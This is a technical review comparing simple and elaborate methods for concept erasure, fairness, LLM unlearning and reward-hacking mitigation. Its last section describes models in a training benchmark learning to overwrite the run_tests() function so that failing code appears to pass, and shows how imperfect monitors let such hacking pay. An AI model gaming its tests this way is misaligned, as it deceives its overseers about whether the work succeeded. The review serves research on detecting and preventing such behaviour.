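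The smaller change matters most when the rest of the model stays unchanged. LEACE and mean projection discard the same direction, so a linear classifier retrained on either output has the same information available. The same is true of SPLINCE, an eraser from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the developer retrains an unregularised linear model to its optimum.

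### Word vectors

The first direct comparison reused the INLP data, which consists of 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. One mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same level. With 7,500 neutral words as a third class, two mean projections reduced accuracy to 34.2%, close to the chance level of 33.3%, and 12 rounds of INLP reduced it to 34.9%. R-LACE also needed only one direction for the two-class task.

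The single mean projection also disturbed the vectors less than INLP did. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* lists the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each method. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43.

INLP's one apparent advantage was on word similarity. Its 35 rounds raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection reached only 0.385. To test whether the later rounds helped by removing subtle traces of gender, the experimenters applied mean projection once, then removed 34 random directions, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The correlation averaged 0.478, with a 95% interval that included INLP's result. Removing 35 random directions without mean projection still gave 0.447, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

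Another test measures whether career or science words lie closer to male names than to female ones. On this test, the first step had to remove gender, but the choice of directions in later rounds made little difference. Removing random directions from the original vectors mostly made the association slightly stronger. Removing them after a mean projection weakened it about as much as INLP did on the career test, and slightly less on the mathematics test.

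### Biographies

A more practical test uses 393,423 online biographies of people in 28 professions. A classifier predicts each person's profession. The true-positive-rate gap for a profession is the difference between the share of its women and the share of its men whom the classifier labels correctly, and the measure of bias is the root mean square of these gaps across professions.

In the R-LACE experiments, the classifier used vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model. The most common gender made up 53.5% of the data.

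| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one R-LACE direction hid gender as well as removing 100 INLP directions did, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. However, removing the 100 INLP directions left a slightly smaller gender gap.

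R-LACE's optimisation does not seem to be what matters either. *LEACE* reports that, on the same kind of data, its closed-form edit, which also removes one direction, reached chance accuracy with a small change to the vectors. R-LACE came close but took around 100 times as long.

Adversarial training did much worse than projection. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues trained BERT on the profession task with two kinds of adversary, one linear and one a small neural network. By the end of training, both adversaries predicted gender at close to chance, yet new classifiers recovered it more than 99% of the time. Using R-LACE to remove one direction from an ordinarily trained BERT lowered gender accuracy to 54.6%, with equal profession accuracy. Adversarial training is known to be unstable, so a better-tuned version might have removed more gender information.

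Mean projection did worse than INLP on BERT vectors, where it cut the gap from 0.153 to between 0.08 and 0.09 and INLP cut it to 0.065. It did better on FastText vectors, an older representation, with a gap of 0.092 against INLP's 0.103 and accuracy two points higher. In both cases, the experimenters computed 28 directions for mean projection, one per profession, rather than a single direction. INLP used 150 classifiers for FastText and 300 for BERT.

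The figures in these papers aren't directly comparable. Before any debiasing, the gap for BERT vectors was 0.145, 0.153, 0.184 or 0.198, depending on the paper. If someone took a baseline from one paper and tested a new method in the set-up of another, the difference between set-ups alone could look like a sizeable improvement.

### Editing every layer

Plain projection did badly at erasing a concept throughout a language model. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun, from the input to every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models. The rival method, SAL, uses an orthogonal projection equivalent to mean projection when the attribute has two values. Both methods equalise the class means, so the better one is whichever damages the rest of the model less.

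In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would have a loss of 2.90. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the damage didn't come merely from losing dimensions. LEACE did less harm than SAL in all seven models.

This is good evidence for the LEACE formula as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction for correlations, because this version of SAL also lacked the constant term that keeps the overall mean in place. The correction can also lengthen some vectors, and at certain layers of some models the activations grew until the calculation failed. Blending the LEACE matrix with SAL's fixed this.

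### What non-linear classifiers can still find

After R-LACE removed one direction from the GloVe vectors, two kinds of non-linear classifier still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. A small neural network reached 81.6% accuracy after mean projection, slightly less than the 85% after INLP. Repeated removal may still have some advantage against non-linear classifiers, since Ravfogel and colleagues found that the accuracy of a support vector machine with a radial kernel fell to chance after 35 rounds of INLP. Those rounds used classifiers for three classes of words, so they could remove more than 35 dimensions. Losing that many dimensions could by itself explain the drop, and a control that removes equally many random directions would test this.

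Later methods try to erase non-linear traces directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural classifier and moves each vector along that classifier's gradient with respect to the vector, so different vectors move in different directions. It calls this "gradient-based projection", but it doesn't change the main model's training gradient. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open and warns that non-linear edits may harm unrelated information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses the same biographies, training new classifiers for gender and profession after each edit and plotting one accuracy against the other.

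### Why erasure may not make decisions fairer

Hiding an attribute and treating people equally are different goals. In BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, removing one R-LACE direction cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gender gap in profession classification only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, with a standard deviation of 0.011 across runs. With LEACE, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, then rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors. Refitting improved the classifier's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

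He and colleagues show why linear erasure can leave a true-positive-rate gap. Erasure equalises the groups' average scores over the whole population, but the gap is measured among people with the same correct answer. If the attribute and the task are associated, equalising the overall averages creates or preserves differences between groups among people with the same correct answer.

Their medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is higher by d for collapsed lungs, with or without a tube. If healthy lungs average m₁ with a tube and m₀ without, the overall averages are m₁ + 0.88d and m₀ + 0.11d. Erasure makes these equal, so

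m₁ − m₀ = −0.77d

Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower. The only exception is d = 0, where the score carries no information about the lung. No linear eraser can avoid this conflict, because it comes from the goal itself.

He and colleagues therefore remove the differences of means within each diagnosis, which takes at most two directions. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the task performance lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. However, the tube remains predictable from the diagnosis. The INLP paper had already addressed part of the problem. Its fairness experiments trained each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen profession, and the 28 mean projections also worked profession by profession. Part of those methods' effect on the gap may come from working within professions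 rather than from the number of directions.

The résumé-screening results of Karvonen and Marks are encouraging for current language models, since a linear edit reduced unequal decisions. But the edit required labelled examples to find the race and gender directions. Without labels, a developer can't compute the group means and so can't use the equal-means theorem. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to avoid the need for labels by inferring directions from people's textual profiles, with tests on BERT, Llama and Mistral. Its debiasing was strongest when it removed 50 directions, whereas the version with labels removes only as many as there are groups. The experiments also delete 50 random directions, which is the right control for a method that removes so many.

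### Adjusting thresholds instead

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), the largest comparison in this area, tests a different simple baseline, which involves no projection. A model gives each person a score, and the developer chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that error rates match. Researchers proposed this method in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets to check those claims.

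Most of the tests used US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. Each of five tasks was tested with 20 algorithms, which included four standard kinds of model, both unmodified and combined with each of five fairness methods where compatible. Each algorithm was trained with 50 random settings. The fairness criterion was equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The violation is the largest difference between any two groups on either rate.

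Two differences in setup distorted earlier comparisons. Threshold adjustment usually had to reduce the fairness violation to zero, while other methods could stop at, say, 0.05 and keep more accuracy. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one fairness method could appear better than another only because its model was better.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first by solving a linear programme to find the most accurate thresholds for any permitted violation. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which means choosing new group thresholds purely for accuracy for every trained model, including those trained to be fair. This undid the fairness constraint as far as thresholds can and made all 1,000 models for a task comparable. They selected the most accurate one on validation data, adjusted its thresholds to each level of violation in steps of 0.01, and compared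 the results with the original 1,000 models on test data.

On every task, adjusting that one model matched or beat all the other methods at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. One of those methods, the correlation remover, is a form of linear concept erasure. It subtracts from each input feature the part that a linear regression can predict from group membership. The best models on these tasks were gradient-boosted decision trees, which linear erasure doesn't protect against because they are non-linear.

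The elaborate methods were still useful. On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, and in two of those cases the method was the correlation remover. These methods helped produce better scores, and thresholds could then provide the fairness. Longer training may explain some of this, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

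All six datasets contained tabular data about people, where standard models probably come close to the best possible scores. In theory, threshold adjustment should do well in that situation, and Cruz and Hardt leave text and images to future work. Threshold adjustment also requires the developer to know each person's group when making a decision, and exact equality can require random decisions for some people. LEACE needs group labels only during fitting, so a developer can still use it in a résumé screener that has no data on an applicant's race.

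## Unlearning: elaborate objectives against subspace edits and tuned simple losses

In debiasing, equal group means guarantee that no linear classifier can find the attribute. Unlearning has no such guarantee, because a model can store knowledge of virology or of a novel in many layers and express it in many wordings. The evidence for an unlearning method is therefore almost entirely benchmark scores, which depend on how the experimenters ran the competing methods.

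Besides WMDP, the relevant benchmarks are TOFU and MUSE. TOFU starts from a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors, and the task is to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a reference model on data that leaves out the forgotten ones. MUSE uses long texts. The forget data are BBC articles in MUSE News and the Harry Potter novels in MUSE Books, which uses a Harry Potter fan wiki as retain data.

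### Objectives that raise the loss

Ordinary training makes a text s more probable. Gradient ascent runs this backwards by minimising the average log-probability of the n forget texts:

L_GA = (1/n) × Σ log p(s)

A log-probability has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result as excessive unlearning, in which the model's answers to unrelated questions also get worse.

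Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on retain data:

L_GD = L_GA + λ × L_retain

Researchers typically set λ to 1, and the forget term then tends to dominate. A similar method, usually called KL, replaces the retain loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the ascent. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

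(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient for each text, multiplied by a weight w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and w are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As the model forgets a text, the weight shrinks and NPO slows down on that text. With β = 0.5, a text that has become 100 times less probable has r^β = 0.1 and a weight of about 0.18.

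The ratio r covers the whole text, so a long text reaches r = 0.01 after a much smaller change per token than a short one does. SimNPO corrects for length and drops the original model from the formula. With its optional margin set to zero, it minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + p(s)^(β/|s|))

where |s| is the number of tokens.

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, class all of these as text-based, because they act on the probability of particular words. Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, acts on activations. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations there, and u a random direction that stays fixed throughout. RMU minimises

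average over forget data of |h(x) − cu|² + λ × average over retain data of |h(x) − h₀(x)|²

RMU trains the model to produce the same meaningless activations, along a direction u unrelated to viruses, whenever it reads text resembling the forget data. Activation ablation instead subtracts a direction that represents the concept.

### What NPO can add to a tuned simple loss

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyse these objectives in linear regression, where they can calculate how far each one ends from a model retrained without the forget data. For a single forget example, gradient difference gives

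gap in the model's output = a/(1 − a) × e, with a = ρk/n

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, n is the number of training examples, and k measures how unusual the example is given the retain data. ρ is the strength of the ascent relative to the retain loss, so raising λ is the same as lowering ρ. If a is 0.5, the gap equals e. If a is 0.9, the gap is nine times e, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. The gap is zero only when ρ is zero, so any ascent overshoots the retrained model.

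NPO replaces a with wa, so a weight of 0.5 turns a = 0.9 into 0.45 and shrinks the gap from 9e to about 0.8e. Halving ρ in plain gradient difference has exactly the same effect. In this analysis, NPO differs from a well-tuned gradient difference only if it gives different examples different weights. This explains why the tuning of λ matters so much to any comparison between the two methods, but it doesn't prove that they perform equally well in a language model, because the result for NPO is a local approximation that holds the weights fixed.

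### Projecting the update, or editing the weights

GRU adds gradient projection to one of these objectives by applying A-GEM's conflict rule to the forget and retain gradients. Because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the retain gradient, GRU uses a running average over recent batches.

On the 5% TOFU task, Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked the angle between the two gradients. Under plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, the gradients became sharply opposed as the retain loss rose. With GRU, the angle and the retain loss both stayed stable. But the projection also slows forgetting because it shortens the gradient. If the cosine similarity between the gradients is −0.8, the projected gradient keeps only 60% of its length.

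Geometric disentanglement is stricter. It keeps only the part of each forget update that is orthogonal to the space of retain gradients, even when the discarded part would have helped. In the regression analysis by Zhao and colleagues, a fixed projection changes k but leaves the a/(1 − a) factor in place. A projection can therefore limit the side effects of gradient ascent without stopping its tendency to overshoot.

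UNLEARN edits the weights instead. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe its three steps. The first trains a low-rank matrix T for each layer on the material to forget, one layer at a time with the others frozen. The second takes each singular vector t of T and removes its overlap with the singular vectors o_j of related tasks that the model should keep:

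t' = t − Σ [(t·o_j)/(o_j·o_j)] o_j

The cleaned vectors make up a new matrix T'. The third step subtracts a blend of the two matrices from the weights:

W' = W − αT' − (1 − α)T

With α = 1, UNLEARN subtracts only what is unique to the material being forgotten. Lower values cause more forgetting and more damage to related tasks.

GROM, from August 2026, dispenses with training altogether. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, run the model once over the forget data and once over the retain data, and record the inputs that reach a chosen weight matrix W. Let X_f hold the s forget inputs, X_r the r retain inputs, and D the wanted change in output for each forget input. They look for an addition P to the weights that minimises

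(w_r/r) |PX_r|² + (w_f/s) |PX_f − D|² + μ|P|²

The terms ask for no change on retain data, the wanted change on forget data, and a small edit overall. The exact solution is

P = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹, where A = (w_r/r) X_r X_rᵀ + (w_f/s) X_f X_fᵀ + μI

Multiplying by A⁻¹ works like a soft projection. Suppose there is one forget input, (1, 1), and the retain and size terms contribute 100 to A along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The edit then responds to inputs in the proportion (0.01, 1). It nearly ignores the first coordinate, on which the retain data depend, whereas a strict projection would ignore it completely.

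For TOFU and MUSE, D pushes the output away from each token in the forget text. Each push is weighted by 1 minus the ratio of the token's frequency in the retain data to its frequency in the forget data, with a minimum of zero, so a character's name gets a weight near 1 and "the" gets a weight near 0. For WMDP, D is cu for every token. This is RMU's target, but it is reached by one calculation instead of a training run.

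### Head-to-head scores from the methods' own authors

Lizzo and Heck compared UNLEARN with six rivals on the 10% TOFU task. They measured forgetting with the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model's answers and the reference model's, and counted a value above 0.1 as success. On Llama 3, UNLEARN reached 0.257, NPO 0.029 and gradient difference practically zero. FLAT, another loss-based method, reached 0.084 and kept slightly more general ability than UNLEARN (0.610 against 0.605, compared with 0.623 for the original model). No other method passed on any of the three models. The table gives no intervals or baseline settings, and the 0.1 cut-off makes the gap between UNLEARN and FLAT look like the difference between success and failure.

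Gradient ascent scored worse on this test than the original model did, because it reduced the model's general ability to 0.000, and a wrecked model is also easy to tell from a properly retrained one. Yet *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a TOFU comparison in which Llama 2 kept an ability score of 0.633 after gradient ascent, down from 0.635. Differences between the models and tasks may account for some of this, but gradient ascent has no stopping point of its own, so it can look harmless or catastrophic depending on when the experimenter stops it.

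Huang and colleagues' table also includes task-vector subtraction, a very simple weight edit that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget data and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. On Llama 2 it tied with NPO on forgetting (0.0069 against 0.0068), while its answers to retain questions overlapped much more with the correct ones (0.981 against 0.895). On the smaller Phi-1.5 it did better than NPO on both measures. This is the clearest case here of subtraction along a single direction in weight space matching or beating an elaborate objective. The advantage is modest, since no method in the table reached the 0.1 threshold.

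MOX, the new method in that paper, is task-vector subtraction with a penalty during fine-tuning that protects predictions on retain data. Huang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and reported no intervals. They show MOX at five strengths but each baseline at one setting. MOX scored 0.0625 at its best strength, but at three of the other four it scored below the 0.0268 of plain gradient difference.

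Batorski and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. Their final score, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100, averages forgetting and retained ability.

| Method | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% | MUSE News | MUSE Books | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 40 | 41 | 48 | 46 |
| Retrained reference | 71 | 70 | 68 | 80 | – |
| Gradient difference | 77 | 53 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| NPO | 71 | 66 | 41 | 57 | 62 |
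| SimNPO | 73 | 70 | 50 | 71 | 60 |
| GROM | 79 | 75 | 56 | 76 | 63 |

GROM leads on every benchmark and is much faster, taking 0.2 minutes on WMDP where the trained methods took 20 to 24. However, the tuning was unequal. GROM's edit strength and retain weight were set separately for each benchmark, while the baselines followed training recipes released by other researchers, such as 500 steps on WMDP. On the 10% TOFU task, raising GROM's retain weight from 100 to 400 would have lowered its score to 68, below SimNPO. The main results have no intervals. Scores from repeated seeds on that task spanned 0.6 points, so GROM's five-point lead over SimNPO there is probably real, but its one-point lead over NPO on WMDP may not be. The WMDP comparison also omits RMU, so it doesn't show whether solving for RMU's target works better than training towards it.

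A strict projection did badly in the same experiments. AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, allows only weight changes that have no effect on a set of protected inputs. Batorski and colleagues gave it the same retain statistics as GROM. On the 5% TOFU task, it preserved general ability almost perfectly but forgot little, for a final score of 52. On a separate test of 50 facts, repeated with ten seeds, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the original answer 32.8% of the time before any edit, 29.6% after AlphaEdit (standard deviation 4.0) and 3.5% after GROM (standard deviation 1.4).

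### Why a single score misleads

On the 5% TOFU task, the retrained reference gets a final score of 71, lower than both GROM and gradient difference. A model never trained on an author will still give answers that share some words with the correct ones by chance. The score counts that overlap as a failure to forget, so it rewards the overshooting that Zhao and colleagues derived. On WMDP, gradient difference scores above the original model even though it reduces accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, to 26%, about the level of guessing.

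The ranking can also depend on which metrics the score includes. Half of the MUSE score is retained knowledge, and the other half averages verbatim recall, factual recall and privacy leakage, which is how easily someone can tell forgotten texts from texts the model never saw. Without privacy leakage, SimNPO overtakes GROM on both collections, by about 58 to 53 on News and 74 to 73 on Books. Privacy leakage is reasonable to measure, but a developer who only wants to stop a model from reciting novels might prefer the ranking without it.

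Almost every unlearning method can make a model forget more by damaging it more. If one method causes more forgetting and another preserves more ability, we can't tell which is better without comparing how much forgetting each causes at the same level of retained ability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this after unlearning has finished. They first chose a measure, extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete on its own. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it gets the rest right, the extraction strength is 0.75. Of the measures they tried, this one gave the ranking of models that changed least when they probed the models in other ways, including a little retraining.

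They then mix the old weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

A smaller α undoes more of the unlearning. For each method, they search for the largest α that preserves a fixed share of the original extraction strength on retain data. If the original value is 0.83 and the required share is 90%, the mixed model must score above about 0.75. They then compare extraction strength on the forget data, where lower is better.

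Before calibration, gradient ascent seemed to be the most thorough method, with extraction strength near zero. It was near zero on the retain data too. NPO retained more and forgot less. The results for Llama-2-7B after calibration look quite different:

| Method | 1%: exact / reworded | 5%: exact / reworded | 10%: exact / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.31 |
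| Gradient ascent | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.24 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| KL | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.32 |

On the exact answers, one of the two simple losses with a retain term comes first every time. NPO nearly ties with KL on the 5% task, and RMU barely forgets on the 10% task. Wang, Han and colleagues ran every method themselves and tuned each one, settling on λ = 2 for gradient difference and λ = 10 for KL. Because they weren't promoting a rival objective, their results are better evidence for tuned simple losses than a baseline row in a paper that proposes one.

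The comparison isn't decisive. The table has no uncertainty intervals, and the calibration is approximate, since retained extraction strength on the 5% task ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. On Phi-1.5, NPO did best on the 1% task and plain gradient ascent did best on the other two. Mixing weights may also be unfair to a method whose effect fades quickly when diluted, if other training settings could have reached the same retention without mixing. Wang, Han and colleagues reply that retuning often failed to reach the required retention and would take far more compute.

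Methods could still differ if their forget loss were matched as well. In a small image experiment with ten seeds, Zhao and colleagues matched each method's average loss on the forgotten class to that of a retrained model. The resulting models still differed widely in how often they recognised the class.

### Gradient routing, where the extra machinery helps

The methods so far try to remove knowledge from a finished model, whereas gradient routing controls where the knowledge goes during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Gradient Routing* on image encoders, a gridworld agent and language models. For unlearning, they add neurons to some layers and train from scratch. On forget data, they mask the gradients so that learning in those layers happens mostly in the added neurons. They then delete those neurons and briefly fine-tune on retain data to repair the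 damage.

The simple baseline is data filtering, which leaves the forget data out of training. With perfect labels it is hard to beat. Cloud and colleagues tested it with some labels missing, using a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Under filtering, the unlabeled forget stories stayed in the training data as ordinary stories, and the model forgot less than it did with gradient routing. Each result averages at least five runs and has a 95% interval. Gradient routing also reduced performance on retained stories, and the reduction grew with the amount of data routed.

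The proposed explanation is absorption. Training on labelled stories builds useful features about forests in the extra neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled stories and already help to predict them, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. A comparison with a rival design supports this. That design also kept the knowledge to be forgotten in a separate module, but switched the module off for unlabelled stories, and it failed whenever any labels were missing.

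Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is the successor, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for forget knowledge and treats the training data in three ways:

- On labelled forget data, it computes the gradient normally and then sets the entries for all other parameters to zero.
- On labelled retain data, it switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them.
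- On unlabelled data, it trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rule for forget data is itself a gradient projection onto a chosen subspace whose directions are individual parameters. The original version masked activation gradients instead, which disturbed the gradients of other parameters and let more forget knowledge leak out.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After removal, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With filtering, all 144 million tokens would have contributed to the model's Spanish. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

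A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the forget data and labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environment articles. Averaged over three runs, SGTM outperformed both filters, with a higher loss on biology at any given loss on other subjects. SGTM needed about 5% more computation than unfiltered training to reach the same general performance.

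The added complexity appears to help here because the method can handle documents with wrong or missing labels, which filtering can't. The evidence comes from very small models, which can't give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss instead. The method also requires control over pretraining, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

### Rewording and retraining

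Two methods with equal scores may have removed the same knowledge or only blocked the same questions. The calibrated TOFU results depend heavily on the wording of the answers. On the 10% task, gradient difference, KL and NPO range from 0.10 to 0.37 on the exact answers but all score 0.12 on reworded ones. In the Phi-1.5 experiments on the 5% task, gradient ascent did best on the exact answers but barely changed the reworded score, which was 0.237 before unlearning and 0.235 after. Gradient difference cut the reworded score to 0.005.

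Translation is a harder version of the same test. After UNLEARN removed facts in English, Llama 3 also passed Lizzo and Heck's test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it failed in Hindi's own script. When they removed the facts in Hindi, the model failed in English. They ran this test only on UNLEARN, so it doesn't show how NPO or gradient difference would compare.

Two unlearning methods that score similarly can differ sharply once the model's weights are stored less precisely. On MUSE Books, verbatim recall fell from 99.6 to 0.0 after SimNPO and to 2.4 after GROM. When Batorski and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, recall rose to 72.5 for SimNPO but only to 2.9 for GROM. This supports the claim that GROM's edit is large enough to survive rounding, which is narrower than their conclusion that GROM removes the content instead of hiding it.

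Retraining a model on the forgotten material shows how much of it the model has to relearn. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. RMU's forgetting was therefore much easier to reverse. SGTM and strict filtering tied, although their scores had differed before retraining.

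A retraining test needs a correction for general damage, since a model that has become worse at everything also starts further from the target. In the children's story experiments with complete labels, gradient routing seemed to resist retraining better than RMU, but the two were level after Cloud and colleagues corrected for gradient routing's worse overall performance. Shilov and colleagues made a similar check by retraining filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. In the later stages of retraining, SGTM's recovery matched the weakly filtered model's.

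A model can unlearn its target correctly and still score above zero on a reworded test. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which each example to forget had similar examples in the retain data. Most unlearning methods left much of the target's influence in place, and in the image experiments, so did retraining from scratch without the target. A model can legitimately know a fact from a source that nobody asked it to forget, so its answers to reworded questions should be compared with the retrained model's answers.

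## Reward hacking: comparisons with projections and other simple methods

A model learns reward hacking during training, so a developer can intervene then. The simplest way is to use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspicious answers, and remove the reward from the answers it flags. A more elaborate method, such as a projection, is worth using only if it works better.

### Penalties and screening

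The model in *Steering RL Training* is told in each of the 992 training problems that `run_tests()` will check its solution, but it has to discover on its own that it can overwrite this function. A correct answer earns 3 points, and properly formatted code earns another 0.5. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones.

Without intervention, the models found the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. The final evaluation used new problems and changed the function's name, so memorising `run_tests()` wasn't enough to cheat. Hacks made up 79% of answers, and another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

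The experimenters tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancels the reward for correctness. Screening drops flagged answers from the batch, so they don't affect the gradient. With a perfect monitor, which has access to the real test results, the penalty cut hacking to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also became better at programming than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the experimenters.

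Screening was slightly worse because it kept correct answers that also overwrote the tests. These aren't hacks by the definition above, so they stayed in the batch and earned full reward. The model therefore overwrote tests more and more often, even though screening removed every successful hack.

Real monitors make mistakes, and a small error rate can be enough to make hacking pay. The experimenters flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels to reduce its accuracy to 90%. One of the three penalty runs then learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15%. In that run, a hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5 points and one that it missed earned 3.5, so the average was

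0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned only 0.5, and most honest answers to these problems were wrong. Raising the penalty to 4 would have reduced the average reward for hacks to −0.1. But a larger penalty does more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

A monitor's accuracy doesn't fully predict how well it will work. A linear probe, a classifier that scores the starting model's activations along a single direction, was only 80% accurate during training, yet no run that used it as a penalty learned to hack. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of hacks. It still gave some protection as a penalty, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack. With either method, the judge's false alarms considerably reduced how much the models learned about programming.

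Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training. The developer adds a system prompt that encourages or permits hacking, then removes it before testing, in the hope that the model will associate hacking with the prompt. The method only partly prevented hacking, and results varied widely between runs. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced programming performance the most.

The benchmark doesn't test any projection of gradients, activations or weights, but its results show where one could be useful. With a perfect monitor, a plain penalty removes nearly all hacking without hurting performance, which leaves little for a more elaborate method to improve. Such a method could help when there is no monitor, or when the monitor consistently misses some kinds of hack.

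### Penalising the size of the gradient

One method that needs no monitor is gradient regularisation, which limits the gradient's length and ignores its direction. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the expected reward J with

J(θ) − γ|∇J(θ)|²

where θ is the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat regions, where a small change in the parameters hardly changes the reward.

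The argument for flatness is that a faulty reward often has narrow peaks. An AI judge may give top marks to a wrong answer because of odd formatting, and low marks to an almost identical answer without it. If similar answers have similar quality, the jump must be an error in the judge's scores. The mathematical version of this argument assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, so the case for flatness in language models rests mainly on experiments.

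Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by moving the parameters slightly along the reward gradient, recalculating that gradient, and dividing the difference by the size of the move. In one experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

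The usual simple baseline is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's predictions move away from those of the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with gradient regularisation on school-level maths problems, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a small AI judge. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 20.7% with no regularisation, 24.2% with the KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. Standard deviations were between 1.7 and 3.8 points, so the advantage over the KL penalty is unlikely to be noise.

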